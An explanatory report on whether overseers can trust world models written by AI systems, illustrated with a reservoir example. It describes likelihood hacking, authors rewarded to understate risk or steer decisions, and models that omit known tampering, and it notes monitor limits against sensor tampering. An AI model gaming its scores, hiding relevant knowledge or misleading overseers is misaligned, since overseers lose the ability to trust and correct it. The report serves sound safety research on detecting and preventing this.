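# Can overseers trust explicit world models written by an optimized AI?

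## What an explicit world model is, and what trusting one would mean

An explicit world model is a written account of how some part of the world produces what people observe in it. A person can read it or a computer can run it to get predictions. Examples include epidemic simulators, flood models and the models banks use to estimate their own losses. Until recently people wrote nearly all such models by hand, but AI systems now write them too. In several proposals for safe AI, the AI system would write down its world model, and people would inspect the model and act on it instead of simply trusting the system's predictions.

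In this report, the *author* is the AI system or person that writes a model, and the *overseer* is the person or institution that must decide whether to accept the model and act on it. The author may have learned to write models in pursuit of a score, and a high-scoring model is not necessarily one the overseer should rely on.

The alternative to a written model is a bare prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, gives an example in which the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. An overseer who receives that number can choose whether to believe it, and can wait until 2030 to see whether it rains.

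Suppose a reservoir operator asks about next month and gets the answer "2% chance of overflow". A very short written model could yield the same number. A severe storm comes in 10% of months, the spillway gate jams in 20% of storms, and the reservoir overflows if and only if the gate jams during a storm. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.20 gives 0.02, and the operator can now check each claim against separate records. If the maintenance log shows that the 20% comes from test openings in dry weather, with the mains power on, the operator can put in 50% instead and see the risk rise to 5%.

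*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls for a world model that can predict the results of an AI system's output and that people can audit. The paper also points out that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and says that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit."

### Three ways of writing a model down

A *probabilistic program* is a computer program that includes random choices and observed data, and so defines a probability model. The reservoir model takes three lines:

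```
storm    ~ YesNo(0.10)
jam      ~ YesNo(0.20)      # would the gate jam in a storm?
overflow = storm and jam
```

Each run of the program draws a month at random, and about 2% of runs end in an overflow. Languages for such programs, such as Stan and PyMC, also let the user supply real observations and have the software infer the unknown quantities behind them. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) lists three basic operations: sampling a value, observing a data point, and adding an arbitrary number to the program's running score. Trusted human modellers have good uses for the last operation, but it is also an obvious one for an author to abuse.

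A *code world model* is a simulator written as ordinary code, which gives the next state of a system for each state and action. For the reservoir:

```
def next_level(level, gate_open, inflow):
    release = 30 if gate_open else 0
    return max(0, level + inflow - release)
```

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) have language models write simulators of this kind for board and card games. Besides the function that updates the state, a game simulator needs functions for the legal moves, what each player can see, the rewards and the end of the game. These functions are deterministic, and chance enters through the moves of an extra "player" who rolls the dice and deals the cards (in the reservoir code, the inflow supplies the randomness). A planning program can then try out many sequences of actions in the simulator before it acts in the real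 game. A language model could also predict each next state directly, but then there would be no simulator code to inspect. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the advantage of code is that it is separate from the language model that wrote it, so people can inspect, replay and verify it independently.

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. One for the reservoir might have two routes to the same disaster:

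```
storm → inflow → overflow
storm → power cut → jam → overflow
```

The diagram can produce the 2% only if each variable also has a rule that sets its probability given the variables whose arrows point into it. With those rules, the graph amounts to a probabilistic program. The arrows make it possible to answer questions about actions. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, contrasts "what will happen?" with "what would happen if I did action a?" If the operator buys a backup generator, the arrow from power cut to jam disappears, and the graph shows which numbers change.

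Records alone may not show whether the arrow belongs there. Jams and storms will coincide in the log whether storms cut the power to the gate motor or wash branches into the gate, but the generator helps only in the first case. Murphy argues more generally that passive data leave a model with hidden mechanisms undetermined, and that it takes an intervention to tell the candidates apart. Here, the intervention could be running the gate on a generator through one storm.

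### How a language model writes one

In most current systems, a language model proposes a world model as code, a computer runs the code on data, the result gets a score, and the language model revises the code, in a repeating loop.

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) describe an early version in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a data set, as a plot or a table, with a plain description of each column, and asked for several probabilistic programs in PyMC. PyMC then fitted each program to the data. They scored each program by either the probability it gave to the data or how well it predicted points left out of the fit. For the next round, they added the best few programs to the prompt as examples, along with a written critique. The critique came from a second call to a language model and was based on the scores and a summary of the data each fitted program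 would generate. The resulting programs matched ones that human experts had written.

In Murphy, the language model has a smaller role. It only proposes new candidates when the best current model predicts badly. Standard statistical methods fit the candidates, weigh them against one another and pick the next experiment, preferring one for which the surviving candidates predict different outcomes. After fifteen experiments on a simulated enzyme reaction, Murphy had recovered the textbook rate law. On another reaction, where the true law was a plain power of the concentration, it had settled on a neat saturating curve with an error of 0.115, above the pass mark of 0.05. A rival system's ungainly seven-variable formula had an error of 0.018. These examples were picked from a larger benchmark and don't rank the two systems, but they do show that a formula that looks like chemistry can predict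 worse than one that doesn't.

Code world models are usually scored by the share of tests they pass. Lehrach and colleagues turn every recorded move into a test of whether the code, given the state and action, produces the next state that occurred. Error messages from failed tests go back to the language model until the code passes every test or the budget runs out. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) adds a step for puzzle games without instructions. Many programs can fit a handful of observations, so the controller keeps prompting the agent to simplify its simulator by replacing special cases with shared rules, while still reproducing everything seen so far.

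For causal graphs, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CauScientist*, let the language model add, delete or reverse one arrow at a time. A checking program refuses any edit that creates a loop. It then computes

BIC = −2 × (log-likelihood of the data) + (number of parameters) × ln(number of samples)

and accepts the edit only if this figure falls, that is, only if the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity. Rejected edits go on a list that the language model sees at its next attempt. On a benchmark network of 37 variables, a language model working alone drew a graph about 62 edits away from the true one, and the best version of the loop got within about 18. Part of the credit belongs to a conventional algorithm, since that version had one available to supply the starting graph.

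*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that language models should explain methods and help with the workflow but never supply causal arrows, because users then can't tell whether an arrow reflects the data or an association picked up from text. *RefineStat* (2025) reports that probabilistic programs requested directly from a language model are often semantically flawed. Its system therefore constrains what the language model can write and resamples parts of a program that do badly on statistical diagnostics. If these concerns are right, trust in a model proposed by a language model depends heavily on the score.

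### One model worked in full

The commonest score for a probabilistic program is its marginal likelihood, and a small example is enough to show what that is. Suppose the operator has records of the gate in three storms. Did it jam? Yes, yes, no. The rate at which it jams, *p*, is unknown, and the model treats the storms as independent once *p* is fixed:

```
p ~ Uniform(0, 1)
for each storm i:
    observe jam[i] from YesNo(p)
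```

The first line is the *prior*, the model's distribution for the unknown quantity before any data. This one is uniform, so every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

The *likelihood* is the probability of the data for one particular value of the unknown. For (yes, yes, no) and a rate of p, it is p × p × (1 − p), which is 0.125 when p is 0.5 and 0.081 when p is 0.9.

Nobody knows *p*, though, so the model as a whole has to average the likelihood over the prior. That average is the *marginal likelihood*:

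∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The same integral gives a probability for every other record the operator might have had. With three storms and two possible results for each, there are eight possible records.

| Data sets | How many | Probability of each | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes, or all no | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two yes and one no, in any order | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| One yes and two no, in any order | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

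So the total is 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/12 = 1. The probabilities must add up to one because exactly one of the eight records will occur. This requirement is called *normalisation*. Karwowski and colleagues use this model as the honest baseline in their experiments, and the setting is small enough for a checker to list every possible data set and add up the probabilities.

Normalisation makes the score a fair comparison, because each program's probabilities for the eight records must sum to one. A rival program that fixes the jam rate at one half gives each record a probability of 1/8, so on (yes, yes, no) it scores higher than the uniform model, 1/8 to 1/12. If the gate had jammed all three times, the uniform model would have scored higher, 1/4 to 1/8. A program can give some records more probability only by giving others less, which penalises a flexible model for its flexibility without anyone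 adding a separate penalty.

The marginal likelihood also determines the predictions. The uniform model gives the four-storm record (yes, yes, no, yes) a probability of 1/20. Dividing this by 1/12, the probability of the three-storm record, gives 3/5, so after two jams in three storms the model puts the chance of a jam in the next storm at 60%. Training code usually works with the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is about −2.48 for the three-storm record. For yes/no data, this logarithm can never rise above zero if the program is a proper probability model, because no record can have a probability greater than one.

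### What the author is rewarded for

In the loops above, the score sorts proposals without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning is a training method that uses the score to change the language model itself, making high-scoring outputs more likely in future. Karwowski and colleagues used it to train a small language model that wrote PyMC programs for three yes/no observations, with the log marginal likelihood of those observations as the reward. This is a *fit reward*, which depends on how well the written model predicts or explains data. An *outcome reward* depends on what happens after someone uses the written model, including what the overseer decides.

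A reward for fit can easily become a reward for consequences by accident, depending on when the data come in. LawZero's essay describes a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to forecast Brazil's results accurately. The player could succeed by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. The operator's forecaster is in a similar position if its score depends on next year's log. If it forecasts a 90% chance of a jam, the operator services the gate, the gate doesn't jam, and the forecast scores poorly. The forecasts that score best are the ones that come true after the operator has reacted to them, so the author has a reason to look for those.

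Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore train only on a fixed data set, and they forbid even choosing between trained versions based on the errors those versions make after release. They call this requirement *consequence invariance*, meaning that no update in training depends on the effects of using the system's predictions. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, state it as a test, which training passes if it would come out the same under any preference about the downstream effects of predictions.

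Two kinds of outcome reward distort a model in different ways. One kind rewards the author for steering the overseer's decision. Suppose the author earns its reward whenever the operator agrees to raise the water level. If it understates the jam rate as 5% instead of 20%, the stated overflow risk falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the operator agrees. The reward favors accuracy only to the extent that the operator might catch the error. LawZero traces the flattery of today's chatbots to a milder reward of this kind, since developers train assistants to please their users.

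The other kind rewards *the success of plans made with the model*. Lehrach and colleagues use a mild version. Their system also writes functions that estimate how promising a game position is, and because there are no recorded answers to test these functions against, they generate several and keep the winner of a tournament. This sort of pressure favours accuracy, since plans made in a false simulator tend to fail in the real game. But it does so only for situations the plans reach, and only where accuracy improves the score used to judge success. An author that earns a point for every month without an overflow can score very well with a model that wrongly puts the jam rate at 90%, because the operator will keep the reservoir half empty. That prevents overflows but leaves the town short of water in August.

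### Valid, candid, adequate

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when it is calibrated and non-strategic. Its answers depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, not on the effects those answers would have. Such a predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or a bad prior. This use of "honest" is reasonable, but it describes how a system produces its answers, and an overseer holding a finished model usually wants to know about the model itself. There are at least three properties the overseer might want, and a model can have any two without the third.

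A model is *valid* if its reported probabilities form a probability distribution over the data. The uniform program for the gate becomes invalid if its author adds one line that doubles the probability it reports for every record, because the eight probabilities then add up to two. The author can disclose the doubling in a comment, so nothing is hidden. The forecast for the next storm is still 60%, because the doubling cancels when one probability is divided by another. But the program now reports 1/6 instead of 1/12 for the operator's record, so it wrongly beats the fixed-rate program, which reports 1/8. Karwowski and colleagues call this kind of failure likelihood hacking.

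A model is *candid* if it includes what its author knows that bears on the overseer's decision. Here, an AI system "knows" something if it has the information and the information shapes its predictions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example of a model that isn't candid. An AI system predicts what security cameras will show under various plans, and some plans tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. A written model of the footage could be valid, and right about every frame under every plan the overseer considers, but leave out the tampering, even though the system had to take it into account to get the frames right. The overseer reads this model and approves a plan that tampers with the cameras.

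A model is *adequate* if it is right in the situations on which the decision depends. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) constructs a case where only adequacy fails. A language model wrote a game simulator from a set of rules with one missing. The simulator matched every move in its test sample, but a planner using it lost more games than it won. The missing rule often mattered in good play but seldom in the random games used for the test. The language model had concealed nothing, because it was never given the rule. The simulator was also valid, because deterministic code puts all its probability on a single next state.

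Validity, adequacy and candour require different evidence. Whether a program is valid depends only on the program, so in principle someone can settle it by analysis, without data or knowledge of who wrote it. Adequacy also depends on the world, so testing it requires observations from the situations that matter, which may be rare or may not have happened yet. Candour is harder to check because it depends on what the author had available and left out of the program, and the code and data may contain no trace of that.

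People who have thought about AI-written models divide into roughly four positions, according to where they think evidence for trusting such a model can come from. Dalrymple and colleagues look to proof. If experts can audit the model and a verifier can prove a safety property relative to it, the motives of the AI that wrote it matter much less. Bengio and colleagues would train the AI so that it never has a stake in what its predictions bring about. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* relies on people to assess the written account, so that the overseer comes to know what the AI system knows. Christiano and colleagues give the grounds for doubt, since an AI system can predict well and give people an account they can follow, yet leave out the fact that would change their minds. The disagreement depends on a few questions that theorems and experiments can address: whether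 rewarding fit to the data produces even a valid model, whether any scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy once the overseer acts on the answer, how misleading a model can be while still fitting all the data, what people and AI systems do when they have a stake in the conclusion, and whether tests can reach the situations where being right matters.

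## The case for proof: check the model, and the author need not be trusted

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Joshua Tenenbaum, argue that AI in dangerous settings needs more than testing. They cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a better theory of structures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users still got around its safety precautions within a day. Tests also depend on future conditions resembling the test conditions, and powerful AI would change the conditions it operates in.

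Their alternative is *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. The world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* works out whether the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

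Without a world model, a verifier can only prove facts about outputs, such as "the controller never orders the gate shut when the water is high." The reservoir operator wants to know whether the town will flood, which depends on what the water does next.

### Checking a proof

Suppose an AI system proposes the rule that the spillway gate opens on any day when the level is 70 or more. The world model is the simulator from the previous section, in which an open gate releases 30 a day. The inflow can be anything from 0 to 20, with no probabilities assigned. The reservoir starts at 50, and the specification requires the level to stay below 100.

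The inflows can follow infinitely many patterns, so no number of simulator runs would cover them all. The AI system therefore supplies a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Here the certificate is the claim that the level always stays below 90. A checker has to confirm three things:

1. The starting level, 50, is below 90.
2. If the level is below 90 today, it will be below 90 tomorrow. When the level is under 70 the gate is shut, and tomorrow's level is under 70 + 20 = 90. When it is between 70 and 90 the gate is open, and tomorrow's level is under 90 + 20 − 30 = 80.
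3. A level below 90 is also below 100.

The second step applies every day, so these few lines of arithmetic cover every pattern of inflows for as long as the reservoir operates. The checker doesn't need to know how the AI system came up with 90, or why. If the AI system had claimed 85, the check would have failed, because a level of 69 can become 89 overnight.

Proofs about real systems can be enormously longer, but the checker can stay small. Dalrymple and colleagues put it at a few hundred lines of human-written code, and people need to understand only that code, not the proof. Steve Omohundro, a coauthor, described how this would work on the forum LessWrong. An untrusted AI supplies a design and a proof that it meets the stated goals, and a trusted system checks the proof before anyone uses the design. The AI's motives don't matter, because the checker rejects an invalid proof regardless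 of who wrote it. As a precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world.

But none of the three steps tested the world model itself, such as whether the inflow can exceed 20 or whether the gate opens when the controller signals it to. So the operator can safely accept a gate rule and a certificate from an untrusted author, but if that author also wrote the world model, the operator needs some other reason to believe the model.

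### Where the world model comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources of a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The reservoir examples are this report's own.

| Level | World model | What it could mean for the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts tomorrow's level |
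| 2 | Machine-generated causal models, tested by whether they give enough credence to models people have made | Hydrologists check that the system takes their own flood model seriously |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts audit in full | Engineers go through every line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | A proof links the simulator to the physics of water |
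| 5 | None; the guarantee holds in every possible world | A proof that the controller never orders the gate shut above 70 |

According to the paper, models written by hand should give people the best grasp of the assumptions, but people probably can't write good enough models of human users, ecosystems or the world economy. One option it suggests for these is to have language models write probabilistic programs. Such programs might be readable by default, because language models learn to code from programs that people wrote. The paper places them at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

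The paper lists predictive accuracy as the main likely difficulty with this method. That is a reasonable worry about a careless author, but an author under pressure to get its model accepted might make convenient assumptions, and only the audit could keep them out of the proof. The level 2 test would help only a little. It could show that the AI system hasn't ignored what scientists already think, but it couldn't expose an omission that the scientists' models share.

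### Uncertainty, and what the guarantee promises

A guarantee doesn't have to rest on a single model. Suppose the reservoir operator isn't sure whether storms cut the power to the gate, and so whether the monthly risk of overflow is 2% or 5%. The specification allows at most 3%. An operator who gives the lower figure a probability of 0.8 can average the two risks:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%

The reservoir passes. If the operator has no good basis for the 0.8, the cautious course is to require safety under both figures, and the reservoir then fails at 5%. Using the 0.8 treats the uncertainty as *Bayesian*, with probabilities attached, while requiring safety under both figures treats it as *Knightian*, without them. The framework allows both, because its formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. The paper recommends using such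 sets for human behaviour in particular, since a model that predicted people accurately would be too complicated for anyone to read. The model can instead list many things people might do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for each of them.

Both methods cover only the possibilities that somebody put into the model. If the author leaves out the power cut, the average and the worst case both come to 2%.

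The paper also gives a simple formula for carrying a guarantee over to the real world. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps. The real system should then be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand per day, this gives 97% for a month but only 69% for a year. The decline is a reason to approve a system for a short period and then verify it again, as the paper suggests.

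The proof can't supply ε, though. It has to come from observation or domain knowledge, and an estimate from ordinary operation may be too low once an AI system searches for plans that pass the verifier. Suppose the model wrongly includes an emergency drain that was never built. Operators who never try to use the drain won't notice the error. A planner looking for ways to store more water may well rely on it, and the verifier will accept the plan.

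### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple has also tried to put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government. ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act in a safety-critical domain only with mathematical guarantees. One group of researchers would design the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects of this kind. A second group would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the results in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

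In 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18m grant to do all the programme's machine-learning work, with a deadline of 1 October. By late November it had abandoned the competition. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities. ARIA moved the money to the toolkit for writing models and checking proofs.

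ARIA then called off the second round of applications in physical domains. According to the programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had been to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA says the pace of progress has proved wrong. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026), who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks unlikely to come in time, so the programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is now putting £22m into eight projects to prove software and hardware secure, ranging from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

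Proof has its best record in software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The old obstacle was the labour required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced that labour. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf language models could write programs with machine-checked proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, Dafny, and 27% in another, Lean. ARIA's essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a team that used general-purpose AI in 2026 to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns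 the original.

Even that theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that copies every file unchanged would satisfy it. ARIA expects such gaps in its own projects, so each eight-week cycle includes a week in which an independent team attacks the verified system. In the call, ARIA warns that the specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit real attacks, and that the assumptions behind the proof may fail in use.

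Work on physical and commercial processes is less advanced. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing and testing tools with industrial partners. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project that uses probabilistic models and PRISM, an established verification program, to check AI systems that analyse business processes.

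These projects matter more for AI-written world models than zlib does, because source code is already a precise description of what a computer should do, while nobody has such a description of a drug shortage. The successes with software are good evidence that people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust, but much weaker evidence that they can get a trustworthy model of a hospital or a river from one. Ammann seems to recognise the difference, since the thesis suggests that verifying models in climate science or epidemiology may mean checking their consistency instead of their correctness, and a consistent epidemic model can still have the wrong infection rate.

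### The gap between the model and the world

Dickson (2024) makes this the central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a verification tool to guarantee that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They had no such guarantee that the rover would land safely or that the computer had no defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate only about 20% of the risk comes from software.

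Biology looks harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that verifies that a given DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a verifier to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

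One reader objected that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because the paper also proposes a much narrower device, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The paper supports both readings. The narrow version is far more plausible because the machine could compare each order with a list, without anyone having to simulate a body, but it would protect people only from what is on the list.

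Omohundro answered Dickson that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. No procedure can verify every possible program, but engineers don't need one if they write programs with verification in mind. The same answer works against some more theoretical objections. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast on every case, but engineers can choose to build systems that are easy to verify.

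Another participant in the exchange pointed out that this freedom applies only within the system. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that it will never set off an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a model of that server and of everything else the program might reach. Omohundro replied to a similar challenge with a more modest aim, which is to secure infrastructure, including the hardware AI runs on, against AI attacks. That is worthwhile, but achieving it would not show that everything a powerful AI does will turn out well.

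Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this as an open problem, because a regulator who receives a certificate needs a reason to believe it applies to the system in use.

### Making the guarantee survive a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect, and they offer several ways to limit the damage, including making the model pessimistic. Under the original gate rule, a single day with the gate stuck shut could take the reservoir from 89 to 109. If the operator changes the world model so that the gate may stick on any two days in a season, a rule that opens the gate at 40 instead of 70 is provably safe. The level stays below 60 on ordinary days, and two stuck days add at most 40. In exchange, the town gives up 30 units of stored water. The guarantee no longer holds if the gate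 sticks for three days.

Another safeguard is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. In the model, the level falls by at least 10 on any day when the gate is open. If a sensor shows the level rising while the gate is open, a *runtime monitor* can hand control to a backup system. Often it isn't safe to only switch the main system off. A self-driving car, for example, still has to get off the road, so the paper proposes giving the backup its own, shorter specification and a world model that assumes less.

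How much a monitor helps depends on how soon the error shows. If the gate sticks when the level is 75, the next reading will be at most 95, and the operator has a day to act. If it sticks at 89, the flood could come before any reading shows the problem. A monitor also depends on its sensors, so it offers little protection against a plan that tampers with them.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to people who think the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. They argue that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too. This is a good argument that accurate models can exist, but it doesn't show that the AI would write its model down in full or that an expert could audit the result. The paper itself accepts that readability and accuracy may conflict where people are involved.

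The case for proof therefore depends most on the audit. Ammann writes that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and must examine those carefully. The programme includes developing tools to help them, for example by finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI would help to write the models, and perhaps to audit them as well. How much such help is worth is one of Ammann's open questions, and the answer still depends partly on "how aligned and reliable these systems are."

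## The case for a disinterested author: train without feedback from consequences

If people need AI to help them write and audit world models, an AI with no reason to slant its account would be useful. LawZero is trying to build one, called *Scientist AI*. Bengio, who leads the research, also helped write the case for proof, but Scientist AI doesn't need a mathematical definition of what counts as safe. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody can write a formula for harm where people and society are involved. Users would instead ask about harm in ordinary language, and the system would answer with a probability.

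The design has two trained parts. The *Predictor* gives the probability that a statement is true, and the *Explainer* proposes statements that might account for what people observe. Fornasiere and colleagues call them the estimator and the generator.

### Recording who said what

People write to persuade, entertain and sell as well as to inform, and a language model that learns to continue their text learns all of these habits. LawZero's answer is *contextualization*, which rewrites the training data so that each claim carries its source. Suppose a contractor's report on the reservoir says "The gate will open in a storm." The rewritten record would be:

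```
The contractor's report of 3 March stated: "The gate will open in a storm."
```

Bengio and colleagues state as plain facts only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proved statements. They record nearly everything else as a *communication act*, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, a record that someone said a gate will open is true even if the gate has rusted shut. Whether the gate will open becomes a *latent variable*, which the data don't show directly and the system has to infer.

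Some invented numbers show the difference this makes. Suppose 80% of such gates are sound. The contractor passes 95% of the sound ones, but also 90% of the faulty ones. The probability that this gate is sound, given the report, is

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

so the report has barely raised it. If the contractor copies out the same report every year, ten more copies add nothing. Fornasiere and colleagues make this point about an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would start to repeat the claim, whereas contextualized text would only improve the Predictor's picture of the people who make it. The 80,000 Hours interviewer objected that today's chatbots mostly reject conspiracy theories already. Bengio largely agreed, and offered biases that most people share as a better example.

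In politics or psychology, almost every record is a communication act. To give the Predictor practice with factual form there, the design requires the Explainer to include "x is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record has someone claiming x, and the Predictor must give that a probability. What the Predictor learns from theorems, programs and measurements must then carry over to people's motives. Bengio and colleagues treat this transfer as an assumption to test, for example by giving the Predictor the same claim in both forms, or in translation. Bengio expects any failure to show up as too many uncertain answers, which would be fairly harmless. It would be worse if the Predictor came to read factual form as "what respected sources say", because it would then be confident and wrong wherever those sources are.

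### Averaging over explanations

Developers train the Predictor to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, which is the set of probabilities that results from updating a prior on the data. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H)

In an earlier post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down. The reservoir operator, for example, is unsure whether storms cut the power to the gate. If the power-cut theory takes three more bits to write than its rival, its prior is one eighth of the rival's. If the maintenance log is also twice as probable under the power-cut theory, the odds are 4 to 1 against it. The previous section used these odds to calculate the average overflow risk of 2.6%.

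A method that kept only the best-scoring theory would report 2%. Bengio prefers the average because several causal models can fit the data even with unlimited observations, and picking one of them can make an AI confidently wrong about harm. According to the post, the most serious danger is a missing hypothesis. A network that gives the power cut almost no probability will almost never propose it, so testing the network's proposals against the data won't reveal the omission. Bengio's main remedy is to make sure the AI considers every theory people have published, which helps if the relevant theory is among them.

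No computer could average over every possible causal model, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates that average. Its training minimises a loss that reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. More computing power can make the approximation closer, but the posterior itself needs better data to become more accurate.

### An explanation that people can read

The Predictor can answer a question in one step, or the Explainer can first propose some intermediate statements. Asked whether the reservoir will overflow next month, the Explainer might propose a chain of causes, and the Predictor would then score each link:

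| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| A storm will come | 0.10 |
| The storm will cut the power to the gate | 0.25 |
| The gate will jam if the power is cut | 0.80 |

If this is the only route to an overflow, the answer is 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.02. The system can try several sets of statements, average the results, and return the statements along with the average. So the operator gets part of a causal graph on request rather than a complete simulator.

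Fornasiere and colleagues say that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure", meaning a causal model with variables named in ordinary words. They expect this to make goals harder to hide. The words should keep their ordinary meanings because they appear in so many contexts. For example, a Predictor that used "jam" in a private sense would do badly on manuals, repair logs and translations.

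This is a promising idea, but the July 2026 design doesn't enforce it. Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor answer with or without the Explainer, and their safety result covers both cases. An overseer who wants readable reasoning would have to require the Explainer. Even then, a neural network produces the 0.25 figure for the power cut, and the operator can't read how it does so.

The Explainer can safely produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the Explainer to an untrusted prover whose work a trusted verifier checks. The Explainer's claim that the gate can never jam does no harm if the Predictor gives it a probability of 1%. LawZero can therefore let the Explainer be inventive and focus its safety work on the Predictor.

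The comparison has limits because a proof checker applies fixed rules, while the Predictor is a trained network that makes mistakes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a clever AI agent trained separately from its guardrail could find questions the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find jailbreaks. He proposes training the two together and keeping the agent away from areas where the guardrail is uncertain. An Explainer rewarded for the Predictor's approval would need similar precautions.

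Scoring also does little to prevent omissions. Suppose the Explainer proposes only "a storm will come" and "the gate will jam in the storm", and the Predictor gives these probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. The combined probability is still 2%, because the 0.20 already allows for power cuts. The operator gets the right number but never learns that a backup generator would help, so the explanation is accurate but not candid. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

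### What consequence invariance forbids

Consequence invariance requires training to ignore the effects of using the system's predictions, whether those effects are real, predicted or merely desired. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also excludes choosing between trained versions by how accurate they were in use, which many developers would consider harmless. Suppose LawZero trains two versions, has reservoir operators try both for a year, and keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often. Those forecasts may have come true more often because they made the operators behave more predictably. The rule therefore lets developers compare versions only by how well they fit the fixed training data. Developers can add the year's events to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations.

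The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own possible answers, which the design treats as hypothetical actions. For example, an operator could ask how the town would react to a published risk of 2%. The rule only stops developers from training the Predictor to prefer one reaction over another.

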